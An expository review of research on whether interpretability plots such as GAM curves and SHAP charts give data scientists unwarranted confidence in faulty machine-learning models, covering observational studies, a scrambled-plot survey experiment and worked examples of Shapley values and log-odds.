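# Do interpretability plots give data scientists unwarranted confidence in their models?

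## What the plots show, and what would count as unwarranted confidence

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples to predict something about a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Data scientists, or practitioners, build and evaluate these models. Their usual first check is accuracy on a test set, a portion of the data that they kept out of training. If the model does well, somebody has to decide whether to deploy it, which means letting it make or inform real decisions.

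Test accuracy is a weaker guide to that decision than it looks. The test set normally comes from the same collection as the training data, so any fault in the collection affects both, and a model that has learned the fault gets the test cases right for a bad reason. Kaur, Nori and colleagues deliberately corrupted a census dataset in several places for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), the paper whose finding that data scientists over-trusted interpretability tools prompted the question of unwarranted confidence. The two models they trained on the corrupted data still scored 0.907 and 0.904 on test data, and no one could detect the corruption from those scores alone.

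Interpretability tools are supposed to fill this gap. This software shows how a model uses its inputs, usually in charts. *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) warns that without such tools, data scientists risk basing decisions on hidden biases and spurious correlations. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used Microsoft package, also lists debugging and regulatory compliance as reasons to want such charts. The underlying hope, which *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work, is that people who can see a system's reasoning can check it for things that accuracy does not measure, such as safety or discrimination. Using the charts as a check is worthwhile only if some models fail it.

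### Glass-box models and post-hoc explanations

A data scientist can chart a model's workings in two ways. One is to build a glass-box model, which is simple enough that people can read its parts directly. The other is to train whichever model predicts best and then use a separate method to explain its predictions, which is called a post-hoc explanation.

The glass-box model that matters most here is the generalized additive model, or GAM. Nori and colleagues write it as

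$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

The outcome is $y$, and $E[y]$ is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of yes. On the right, $\beta_0$ is a constant, the score before any feature has contributed. Each $x_j$ is one input feature, such as age, and each $f_j$ is a curve for that feature alone. The curve works as a lookup table that gives a number for each age. The model adds the numbers from all the curves. The link function $g$ connects that sum to the probability, and for yes-or-no outcomes it is normally the log-odds.

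Log-odds cause much of the trouble with these charts. If an event has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.27 to about −1.0, and a probability of 0.80 to about 1.4. Log-odds have no minimum or maximum, so a model can keep adding contributions without producing a probability above 1.

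A GAM consists of a constant and its curves, so a plot of $f_j$ shows part of the model exactly. InterpretML's version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, can also include terms for pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. This transparency need not reduce accuracy. In the developers' own comparison on census income data, the Explainable Boosting Machine and LightGBM, a popular but opaque tree-based model, both scored 0.928 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

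Many models do not come apart so neatly. The one in SHAP's *Census income classification with XGBoost*, a tutorial notebook for a widely used post-hoc tool, combines over a thousand decision trees, and nobody can read a thousand trees. SHAP deals with this by borrowing a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features take the place of the players, and the payoff is the distance between one prediction and the average prediction. A feature's SHAP value is its share of that distance. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the Shapley formula, which in slightly condensed notation is

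$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $i$ is the feature whose share we want, and $S$ is any group of the other features, including the empty group. The term $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when the calculation uses only the values of the features in $S$. The square bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ when all the features are revealed one at a time in random order. The sum is therefore the average change over every possible order.

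Lundberg and Lee prove that, once $v$ is fixed, this is the only additive division that meets three conditions. The shares plus the model's average output must equal the prediction, an absent feature must get no credit, and a feature must not lose credit when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. The theorem concerns the fairness of the division, not the quality of the prediction.

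The finished chart also doesn't show how $v(S)$ handles an absent feature. Suppose the calculation uses a person's marital status, which is married, but not their education. It can average over the education levels of married people only, or over those of everybody. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two answers agree in general only when the features are independent, and describe this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values the first way, then offer independence as an optional simplification for computing them. So two charts of the same prediction, both correct by their own definitions, can have bars of different lengths.

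### One prediction, worked through

An invented model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from two features, "married" and "education". For one person, the model's output on the log-odds scale is −1.0 when the calculation uses neither feature, 0.2 with "married" only, −0.4 with "education" only, and 1.4 with both. The features can be added in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half.

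| Order of entry | Change when "married" enters | Change when "education" enters |
|---|---|---|
| "married", then "education" | 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2 | 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 |
| "education", then "married" | 1.4 − (−0.4) = 1.8 | −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The two SHAP values sum to 2.4, the distance from −1.0 to 1.4. As a probability, the output rises from about 0.27 to about 0.80.

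"Married" adds 1.2 on its own and 1.8 once education is included, so it doesn't add 1.5 in either order. The model gives an extra 0.6 to people who have both, and the Shapley rule splits that extra evenly between the two features. A GAM without pair terms could not contain such an extra. A reader can't tell from a chart with two bars, 1.5 and 0.9, which kind of model it describes.

A reader may mistake the numbers for probabilities. This mistake can be noticed with 1.5, since no probability exceeds 1, and such values do confuse people. asstergi (2018), in *Output value in binary classification task is outside [0, 1] range*, a question on the SHAP project's GitHub page, asked how anyone could interpret them. The reply was that they were log-odds. The mistake is harder to notice with the 0.9 for education, because "90 per cent" looks sensible. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds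 by about 4.5, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. From −1.0, adding 1.5 takes the probability from 0.27 to 0.62, a rise of 35 percentage points. From 3.0, it takes the probability from 0.95 to 0.99.

A reader may also mistake the 1.5 for a causal effect and conclude that this person would earn less if divorced. The SHAP value only describes how the model's output changes with its inputs, and being married may simply be correlated with age or a settled career. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, demonstrates this mistake on simulated data about software subscriptions, where the true effects were known. The SHAP plots showed customers who reported more bugs as more likely to renew, although reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering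 one had a negative effect. Customers who needed the product used it more, encountered more bugs, reported more of them and renewed anyway.

Any reader would question a chart that seems to show that more bugs are good, but another error in the same simulation is harder to notice. The plots gave advertising a positive contribution to renewal, although its true effect was zero. That result looks plausible, and Dillon and colleagues remark that a company could easily have acted on it and discovered the mistake only after spending the money.

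Both of these are mistakes about what the numbers mean. But even someone who reads the numbers correctly can't tell from them whether the data were right. Suppose a data-cleaning script had filled every gap in the marital-status column with "married", and the gaps were mostly in the records of high earners. The model would learn that "married" goes with high income, partly because of the script. Its four outputs could still be −1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and 1.4, in which case the SHAP values would again be 1.5 and 0.9 and the chart would be identical. The formula uses the model's outputs and has no term for whether the data were right, so the sum balances even if the model is corrupted. A GAM has the same limitation, because its curve shows exactly what the model learned, including whatever it learned by mistake.

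### Three kinds of chart

Interpretability tools usually offer a global explanation, a dependence plot and a local explanation, and a fault that is obvious in one can be invisible in another.

A global explanation ranks the features by their influence over the whole dataset. SHAP's basic version is a bar chart in which each bar is the average size of a feature's SHAP values, ignoring sign, so it shows neither the direction of the influence nor its spread. In SHAP's census notebook, capital gains change a few people's predictions by a large amount, while age changes everybody's by a smaller amount, and an average can make these patterns look alike. A more detailed summary plot shows the difference by drawing a dot for every person.

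A dependence plot shows how one feature's contribution changes with its value. The horizontal axis shows the feature's value, such as age, and the vertical axis shows the contribution. For a GAM, the plot is the curve $f_j$. For SHAP, it is a scatter plot with one dot per person, and dots at the same age can lie at different heights because the effect of age in the model can depend on the other features. In the invented example, the dots for "married" would sit higher for people with more education.

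A local explanation breaks down a single prediction. For the person above, it would start at −1.0, add a bar of 1.5 for "married" and one of 0.9 for "education", and end at 1.4. For a GAM, the tool reads one number off each curve and sorts the numbers by size.

One of the faults that Kaur and colleagues planted in their census data is a good test of the three kinds of plot. For 10 per cent of the people with incomes above $50,000, they replaced the true age with 38, the average age in the data, which imitates a common way of filling in missing values. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income. On a dependence plot the error appears as a spike at 38, and a reader who knows that earnings do not jump at 38 and fall back at 39 has reason to check the data. A ranking of features would show only that age matters, which everybody expects. The local explanation for a 38-year-old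 would show a long bar for age, with no 37-year-old for comparison. Even the dependence plot helps only if the reader has the knowledge to find the spike suspicious, and the marital-status error described above would not produce a spike.

### Four things that studies measure

"Confidence" can refer to several different things in this research, and a result about one of them often gets repeated as a result about another. Kaur and colleagues asked for four separate ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7:

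1. confidence in one's reading of the chart (do I understand what this shows?);
2. confidence in the explanation (is what it shows reasonable?);
3. confidence in the model (is the model underneath reasonable?);
4. willingness to deploy, or the deployment rating (is the model ready for real use?).

These can, and sometimes should, move in opposite directions. A data scientist who spots the spike at 38 and knows what the axes mean ought to be very sure of the reading and therefore doubtful about the model. Another may find the chart baffling but be ready to deploy the model anyway because its test accuracy is high. Confidence in the explanation is the hardest of the four to interpret, because "reasonable" might mean that the chart is faithful to the model or that it fits what the reader believes about the world. A faithful chart of a bad model ought to score high on the first meaning and low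 on the second.

None of the four ratings measures whether the person read the chart correctly. That requires questions with right answers, and people's ratings can differ widely from their accuracy on such questions. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), an experiment on explanations of model predictions, accuracy was 0.36 without any explanation and 0.39 with the fullest version, a difference well within chance. Mean confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92 overall, and from 3.46 to 3.90 among wrong predictions alone. Confidence rose when the explanation included data, and adding a written narrative to the same data made no significant difference.

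The deployment rating also needs care, because a participant who gives a model 6 out of 7 for readiness has only stated an opinion about deploying it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how operators come to rely on machines, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Workload, time pressure or the effort involved can make people rely on a machine more or less than they trust it.

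### When confidence is unwarranted

The terms for misplaced reliance come from aviation and industrial control. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. These terms are a little harder to apply to interpretability tools, because a data scientist can over-rely on the chart, the model, or both. Someone who takes a chart at face value misuses the chart, but whether they also overrate the model depends on what the chart shows. Disuse is a problem here too, because someone who gives up on a confusing dependence plot will not see the spike.

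Lee and See describe calibrated trust, which lies between misuse and disuse, as trust that matches what a system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. A person with poor resolution trusts systems of very different quality almost equally.

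Calibration is easy to define but hard to measure, because model quality and a seven-point rating have no common unit. We can't tell from the rating alone whether a 5 is too high for a model with 90 per cent test accuracy and a corrupted age column. The answer also depends on what the model is used for. The subscription model that linked bug reports to renewals was good for forecasting revenue but would have been a very bad guide to product policy.

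*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as warranted if a change in the model's trustworthiness would change the trust. By this definition, even trust in a good model is unwarranted if people would have trusted it just as much had it been bad. This is the right standard for a chart meant to catch bad models. A rise in trust does not by itself show that the trust is warranted. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a set of studies with people who were not machine-learning experts, trust rose when the researchers made the model fairer, but it also rose when they changed the design of the visualization, rather than the model, so that the model seemed less biased.

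Unwarranted confidence is confidence that is higher than the model's quality justifies and that does not fall when the model is faulty. The ideal experiment to test whether plots produce it would randomly assign data scientists to four groups and ask them how confident they are in the model and how willing they are to deploy it.

| | Without plots | With plots |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | A | B |
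| Faulty model | C | D |

The most important comparison is between group D, which rates the faulty model with plots, and group C, which rates it without them. If D's ratings are higher than C's, the plots have given unwarranted confidence. If they are lower, the plots have worked as intended. Group C is necessary because people may overrate a faulty model from its accuracy figure alone, and the plots don't cause that confidence.

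The comparison also needs the sound model, because plots might lower everyone's ratings simply by making people nervous. D would then fall below C even though nobody had noticed the fault. Comparing the gap between B and D with the gap between A and C shows whether plots improve resolution. Plots can improve resolution and still raise confidence in the faulty model. If both models get 4 out of 7 without plots, and with plots the sound one gets 6 and the faulty one 5, the plots have helped people tell the models apart but have also increased confidence in a model that deserved less.

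For the test to be fair, the fault has to leave some trace on the plots, as the spike at 38 does but the marital-status error does not. Otherwise, a high rating would reflect the limits of the plots rather than a failure to read them. The groups should also see the same information apart from the plots, including similar test accuracy for both models, or differences in accuracy could explain differences in the ratings.

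Studies that fill only some of the cells answer narrower questions. High ratings in group D alone show that people are confident in a faulty model, but not where that confidence came from. Comparing B with D tests whether people who have plots respond to faults, but can't show whether they would have done better or worse without the plots. An experimenter can also keep the model fixed and scramble the plots, to test whether a chart's content affects confidence or its presence is enough. This question is close to the main one but separate from it, because the model is equally good or bad in both groups.

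## Watching and interviewing data scientists at work

To test directly whether data scientists notice a fault on a chart, Kaur and colleagues planted one and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work. They used contextual inquiry, a method in which researchers watch and question people doing a realistic task.

To make the faults realistic, Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists about what goes wrong in their everyday work. Five of the six problems concerned the data: missing values filled in badly, data that go out of date, one category recorded under several names, two features that carry the same information, and numbers cut into arbitrary bands. The sixth was that it is hard to improve a model by studying a handful of its mistakes. They acknowledge that six interviews cannot produce a complete list, but theirs agrees with earlier research on machine-learning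 pitfalls.

The researchers then built all six problems into one task using the Adult Income dataset, a public set of 1994 US census records that gives each person's age, education, marital status and occupation, and whether the person earned more than $50,000. Each participant received a printed tutorial and a notebook, a document that combines runnable code with text and charts. The notebook contained the altered data, a trained model, and global, dependence and local charts. The researchers randomly assigned six participants to see charts of a GAM and five to see SHAP charts of a LightGBM model.

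The participants worked with machine learning but were not experts in GAMs or SHAP, rating their familiarity at 4 out of 7 on average. They had spent an average of two years in their current role. They explored the notebook freely and then answered ten questions, six of which targeted one problem each. For every question they rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they understood the charts and that the explanations were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues did not ask these participants how confident they were in the model or whether they would deploy it, but saved those two ratings for a later survey of 197 people.

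### What the participants noticed

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Data out of date | A question on whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Too few cases to debug from | A request to improve accuracy using local explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |
| Badly filled gaps | An age of 38 for 10 per cent of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 |
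| Redundant features | Education present twice, as "Education" and "EducationNum" | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands | Weekly hours cut into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate types of employer | 1 |

Kaur and colleagues report an average of 2.5 problems per person, although the counts in their table come to 2.6. The scoring was generous, since participants got credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing when answering the relevant question.

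Even this average overstates how much the charts helped. Nobody needed a chart to find the two problems that most people noticed, and neither was a fault in the data. Asking whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work told people where to look, and the debugging question only required them to see that 20 cases were too few. These two questions produced 18 of the 29 successes. The four faults that the researchers planted in the data produced the other 11, out of a possible 44, an average of one success per person.

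Some of the planted faults are hard to see even for a careful reader. A chart of employer types shows separate scores for "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker", and both look like ordinary categories unless the reader asks how they differ. When education is in the data twice, the model can split its importance between the two copies, so each has a plausible score that understates how important education really is.

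On average, people rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 wrong predictions, where most people had seen the difficulty. So the ratings could fall when people recognised a problem, but most people did not recognise the planted faults.

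Neither figure measures trust in the corrupted model. The 5.6 is only about reading the charts. The 5.0 is more worrying, but "reasonable" is ambiguous, as described earlier. Kaur and colleagues also gave participants a standard questionnaire on trust in the tool before and after the task. The average rose from 3.70 to 3.90, a change too small to interpret with 11 people.

### The spike at age 38

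The badly filled gaps are the best example to follow in detail because they leave an obvious mark on the chart. A small change to the data is enough to produce it. In an invented sample of 1,000 people, 250 earn more than $50,000. Twenty-five people are aged 38, and 8 of them are high earners, a rate of 32 per cent. Suppose weChange the recorded age to 38 for 25 high earners of other ages (10 per cent of all high earners). The data now show 50 people aged 38, of whom 33 are high earners, a rate of 66 per cent. The rates at 37 and 39 barely move.

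An increase from 32 to 66 per cent at a single age is a jump of about 1.4 in log-odds. A model trained on these records learns the jump, and the chart for age shows it as a spike.

A question in the notebook was about the relationship between age and income. Someone who found the spike suspicious could count the people of each age in the data. They would find far too many 38-year-olds, and see that all the extra ones were high earners. They could then easily guess that missing ages had been filled in with the average.

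Four of the 11 participants at least suspected a problem. One participant using GAM charts said that age 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence on income, and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Kaur and colleagues present this as an example of misuse, although "not sure why" might have counted as noticing the fault under their scoring rule.

This participant correctly read the chart, which showed a spike at 38 that raised the predictions. But they took the chart as a reason to believe the pattern, when it was only evidence that the model had learned it. A better grasp of the axes would not have prevented this mistake, so it differs from mistaking log-odds for probabilities. It is also more dangerous when someone is deciding whether to deploy a model, because the participant saw evidence of the fault and was reassured by it.

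### How the charts gained trust

Taking a chart at face value was the most common pattern Kaur and colleagues described. Novelty seems to have encouraged it. The participant who accepted the spike had never used a tool that visualized a model, and said of this one, "It's very transparent, and that makes me trust it more." A GAM's charts are transparent, which is a reason to trust what they show about the model, but data scientists still have to check the model itself.

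Some participants also trusted the tools because of their reputation. Both tools are public and widely used, and one participant with SHAP charts reasoned that such a tool "must be doing something right". Another said they didn't fully understand SHAP values, but thought a popular tool must show them for a reason. This is partly reasonable, because thousands of users would probably notice if a package miscalculated. But none of those users has seen the dataset in this notebook, so the tool's popularity is no evidence about the spike.

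Some participants used the charts to explain away suspicious observations. One ran several tests on the data, concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7. Running a second test was a good instinct, but this one could not have exposed the fault. It used the same corrupted records as the model, so the two were expected to agree. It also compared only averages, presumably the average ages of high and low earners, which would not reveal a spike at one age.

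Two participants, by contrast, made too little use of the tools. One complained that the GAM charts were a visualization with no interpretation. The other could not work out how SHAP arrived at its values, wanted to recheck every earlier answer, and eventually decided that the charts showed little that one couldn't infer without them. This participant also noticed that the axes covered different ranges in different charts, and called it a "cardinal sin of visualization". Many of the others missed this and misjudged how much each feature contributed to individual predictions.

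### The same task at a bank

In a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) repeated the study with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. The results only partly agreed with those of the original study.

Baghele replaced the census data because both tools use the Adult Income dataset in their own examples, so practitioners might know it too well. The new data described people with a line of credit secured on their home, and the model predicted who would repay. The equivalent of the age fault was in a feature that records how many months, on average, a person's accounts have been on file. Baghele set this feature to its average, 78, for 10 per cent of the good payers, which produced a spike at 78.

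Nine of the ten participants noticed it. They noticed the less visible faults no more often than participants at the technology company had. Two people noticed the redundant features, one the arbitrary bands and one the duplicate categories. Mean confidence was 4.91 that they understood the explanations and 4.57 that the explanations were reasonable.

Baghele also asked about deployment, and the average rating was only 2.85 out of 7. One would expect a higher rating if the charts had given people unwarranted confidence in the model. But the low rating is only weak evidence that the charts protected them, because participants' reasons included the model's low accuracy, which they could have known without any chart, and explanations they found unclear.

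Nine of ten people saw the spike at ING, compared with only four of 11 in the other study. By a standard exact test, chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 40, although this is also the widest gap among the five problems that the two studies share. The method may have contributed, because participants at ING thought aloud, so their passing doubts were recorded, and Baghele counted it as proper use if they merely said they would look into something. The data may also have mattered. Baghele suspects that familiar features lead to more misuse because people bring their own expectations to them. Most people can invent an explanation for a pattern in age and pay more easily than for one in months on file.

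Some of the disagreement is also about labels. Baghele found little misuse, with nobody relying on a tool's popularity, but found disuse in five of the ten participants. In one example of disuse, a participant said that the chart made sense, called the jump interesting, asked "Why does that jump happen at that peak?" and then rated both kinds of confidence at 7 without pursuing the question. The technology company's participant did almost the same thing with age 38, and Kaur and colleagues called it misuse. Both participants saw the fault and carried on, so counting who noticed a fault overstates how many people would have acted on it.

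Samples this small can show that a mistake happens and the reasoning that leads to it, but not how common it is. If four of 11 people notice a fault, the true proportion among similar data scientists could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 69 per cent. All the participants also worked for one of two employers, and in the thesis a single researcher did all the coding because the recordings were confidential.

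The other difficulty is that everyone in both studies had charts and a faulty model, and adding more data scientists of the same kind would not solve it. They all belong in group D of the experiment set out earlier, so we can't tell whether the charts raised or lowered anyone's confidence. We also don't know how people behave when nobody is watching. One ING participant, after answering a question, asked whether the answers were boring. An hour with a researcher and somebody else's model may make people voice more doubts than usual, or it may make them less thorough than they would be with their own model.

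### Experts and novices

Several of these mistakes seem to come from inexperience, which suggests that experts would avoid them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 experts and 11 novices interpreted SHAP charts of a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Participants thought aloud as they explored the data, the model and the charts in a notebook, then answered ten multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer.

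The novices answered 80.9 per cent of the questions about the charts correctly and the experts 74.2 per cent. With groups this small and a standard deviation of about 17 points in each, the gap could easily be chance. The experts were about as confident as the novices, with a mean rating of 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.95.

The two groups worked differently. Novices moved quickly from the data to the SHAP charts, studied them closely and went back to them before answering. Experts started with their own ideas about the data, skimmed the charts and often wrote code to test a hunch directly. Naqvi and colleagues think this explains the scores, since people who had studied every chart could recall more of them. That is plausible, and it also means the ten questions rewarded attention to the charts more than judgement about the model.

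Two novices' remarks illustrate the risk of relying on the charts. One answered a question by saying that, according to the plot, women were more likely to survive. Another remembered a dependence plot as showing that men were more likely to survive. Women survived the Titanic at a far higher rate than men, so the second novice had almost certainly misread or misremembered the plot. The local explanation of an individual prediction could have corrected the error, but the novice judged that the prediction fitted the plot and took the explanation as confirmation.

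Experts had a different problem. Even after the tutorial, some could not work out how SHAP calculated its values, and one was unsure whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. Many responded by ignoring the charts. Several noticed signs that the model had overfitted to a few odd data points, but blamed SHAP for what they saw. Only two recognized that the faults were in the data and the model, and that SHAP had revealed them.

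A data scientist who sees a strange pattern and blames the charting tool is sceptical of the explanation when they should doubt the model. If they then discard the charts, the model's fault remains. Naqvi and colleagues did not ask for deployment ratings, so we don't know whether these experts would have gone on to use the model.

The paper concludes that the same polished plots prompt scrutiny in experts and misplaced trust in novices. The participants' behavior supports the claim about experts well, but the claim about novices goes further than the evidence. The researchers planted no faults, and relying on SHAP helped the novices score at least as well as the experts. The study shows that novices would be vulnerable if a chart reflected bad data, but not that they were wrong to trust the plots in this case.

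The experts also had little experience. Their time in the job averaged 23 months, and three of the 12 had six months or less. All the participants were between 21 and 30 years old, so the study provides little evidence about people with ten or 20 years of experience. Naqvi and colleagues meant to divide the groups by a test of knowledge about AI, with experts scoring 67 per cent or more, and to override the score in rare cases after an interview. In their table of participants, however, seven of the 11 novices scored above that line and one expert scored below it. The researchers' judgement therefore determined the label for about a third of the sample. They made that judgement before the task, so performance on the task did not influence it.

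Naqvi and colleagues had trouble finding participants, which matters for other studies too. They first advertised on LinkedIn and on machine-learning forums on Reddit, and received 400 responses with high scores on the knowledge test. The interviews showed that most of these participants lacked the knowledge their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded the whole round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and trusted contacts. This time 108 people qualified, and 23 of them completed the study. The researchers also dropped a questionnaire that asked people to rate their own knowledge, because almost everyone gave themselves high marks.

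The researchers caught the problem because they spoke to each person on camera, which an anonymous online survey doesn't allow. A recent survey that relied on a test score or self-description to identify data scientists could include many people who aren't data scientists, and some of its answers could come from a chatbot. Small observational studies have few participants, but the researchers know who took part.

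### Checking a model and persuading other people

In all of these studies the participants worked alone. At work, data scientists show their charts to managers, auditors and clients, often to get a model approved. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields including banking, healthcare and transport, about what they used interpretability for.

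Interviewees said they used interpretability partly to check their models, by ranking features to see whether a model relied on plausible ones and by examining individual cases where it behaved oddly. They often did this with people who knew the subject, such as doctors or business analysts. A data scientist in healthcare said these discussions sometimes revealed incorrectly coded features, or a feature that was overwhelmingly biasing the results. Most of the technology company's participants missed this kind of fault on their own. At ING, four of Baghele's ten participants also wanted to ask the business side whether the explanations made sense.

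The interviewees were generally uneasy about post-hoc tools too. Many had tried SHAP and LIME. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it, and one practitioner in finance got very different results from one run to the next. He found SHAP consistent, but would not go so far as to call it good enough.

The other purpose was persuasion. Many interviewees told Hong and colleagues that convincing others to trust a model was often their top priority in interpretability work. The same practitioner in finance described giving plots to internal audit and compliance staff so they could explain his models further up the organisation. As they came to trust his work, he gained more freedom to choose model types and faced less demanding monitoring. A few interviewees implied that just including an explanation was enough to win trust, because colleagues and users took it as a sign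 of diligence.

One of the four people whom Baghele interviewed before the inquiry gave a similar account. This data scientist presented results to the business side using rankings of features, so that the audience would recognise an important feature and agree that it made sense. The same person also found the tools helpful for locating errors. But these two uses create different incentives. A spike at age 38 is useful to someone checking a model for errors, but someone presenting the model would have to explain it, and would find it easier to show a ranking in which age is simply an important feature. This is a point about incentives, not something the researchers observed, and none of the interviewees reported hiding a fault in this way.

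Even experienced users do not seem to understand the tools fully. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), a study of 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company, found that they had nearly identical difficulties despite their different tasks. The study traces these difficulties partly to the social nature of the work and to inconsistent practices between teams. In a follow-up with seven practitioners, even those who considered themselves experts were "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching. This fits the Titanic study, in which the experts had used similar tools but still could not work out what the numbers meant.

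Hohman and colleagues had earlier built Gamut partly to observe how data scientists try to understand a model. According to Baghele's summary of their findings, data scientists used both global and local explanations to answer their questions, and preferred interactive charts. One of the technology company's participants wanted something similar, a tool that could follow up once the user had formed a view. A preference for interactive charts is not evidence that people find more faults when they use them.

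Interviews record only what people remember and are willing to admit, and few data scientists would volunteer that they had used a persuasive chart to win approval for a bad model. Hong and colleagues also found their interviewees through acquaintances and the acquaintances' contacts, and most were data scientists, so the study includes few of the auditors and managers who are shown the charts. The interviews are good evidence that persuasion is a common use of these charts, but they provide no evidence of how often it has put a faulty model into service.

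One interviewee, a design manager who worked with machine-learning teams, did worry that when enough colleagues are rushing ahead and vouching for a system, people are inclined to go along and build on it. He told Hong and colleagues that the result is "layered assumptions on top of assumptions".

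## An experiment with genuine and scrambled plots

Kaur and colleagues could not tell how common the mistakes were from watching 11 people, so they ran an online survey experiment with 197 data scientists. The experiment added ratings of participants' confidence in the model and willingness to deploy it.

The researchers advertised on mailing lists inside a large technology company and on social media, and accepted anyone who rated their own machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. They received 253 responses and discarded 56 that were gibberish or had the same text in every box. The remaining participants took an average of about 44 minutes, and each received a $20 gift card. More than a fifth of the responses were unusable, so some careless answers probably got past the filter. Careless answers make differences between groups harder to detect, which matters here because several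 of the main results are findings of no difference.

### How the scrambling worked

Participants saw the same altered census data, models and charts as in the observed sessions, but they couldn't run code. Instead, they saw the output of commands that people in those sessions had often run, along with a description of the data and a tutorial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a tool and to genuine or scrambled charts, which gave four groups: GAM with genuine charts (49 people), GAM with scrambled charts (51), SHAP with genuine charts (51) and SHAP with scrambled charts (46).

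The researchers scrambled charts by rearranging the feature names so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared as the most important, and vice versa. An invented ranking of four features shows the effect.

| Length of bar | Name on the genuine chart | Name on the scrambled chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Marital status | Native country |
| 0.7 | Age | Race |
| 0.2 | Race | Age |
| 0.1 | Native country | Marital status |

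Both charts are for the same model, but the scrambled one is a reason not to deploy it. Someone who believes that chart should conclude that the model relies on the wrong things, and someone more suspicious might conclude that the tool is broken.

The researchers scrambled only the global and local explanations. The dependence plots and GAM curves stayed genuine, so all four groups could see the spike at age 38. One participant with scrambled GAM charts asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" The scrambled groups could also use the genuine curves to catch the manipulation, since a feature with a steep curve could now be at the bottom of the ranking.

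Participants answered four blocks of questions about the ranking of features, the effect of age, one correct prediction and one wrong prediction. Each block had a multiple-choice question with a right answer, an open question and ratings of the three kinds of confidence. At the end, they rated how ready the model was for deployment, gave their reasons, and described how they would persuade a customer to deploy it or not to deploy it.

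Kaur and colleagues registered eight outcomes before they analysed anything, so they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards.

| Outcome | Scrambled compared with genuine | GAM compared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the four multiple-choice questions | No difference | GAM higher |
| Confidence in one's reading of the charts | No difference | GAM higher |
| Mental effort, on a standard questionnaire | No difference | GAM lower |
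| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Scrambled lower | GAM lower, with scrambled charts only |
| Deployment rating | No difference | No difference |
| Suspicions voiced about the data or model | No difference | No difference |
| Suspicions voiced about the tool | No difference | No difference |

"No difference" means only that the tests found none, so there may still have been one. The plan allowed for five comparisons on each outcome, 40 in all, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about two of 40 would come out positive by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in confidence in the model, though, because the p-value for that result was far below 0.001.

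### Half the participants could not explain the axis

All the charts have an axis for the score, labelled "Score" in the GAM tool and "Shap value" in SHAP. The score is the feature's contribution to the model's output. The researchers asked participants what it represented, and three of the researchers sorted the responses until they agreed on how to classify each one.

| Description of the score axis | Local explanations | GAM curves and dependence plots | Global explanations |
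|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Did not understand it | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

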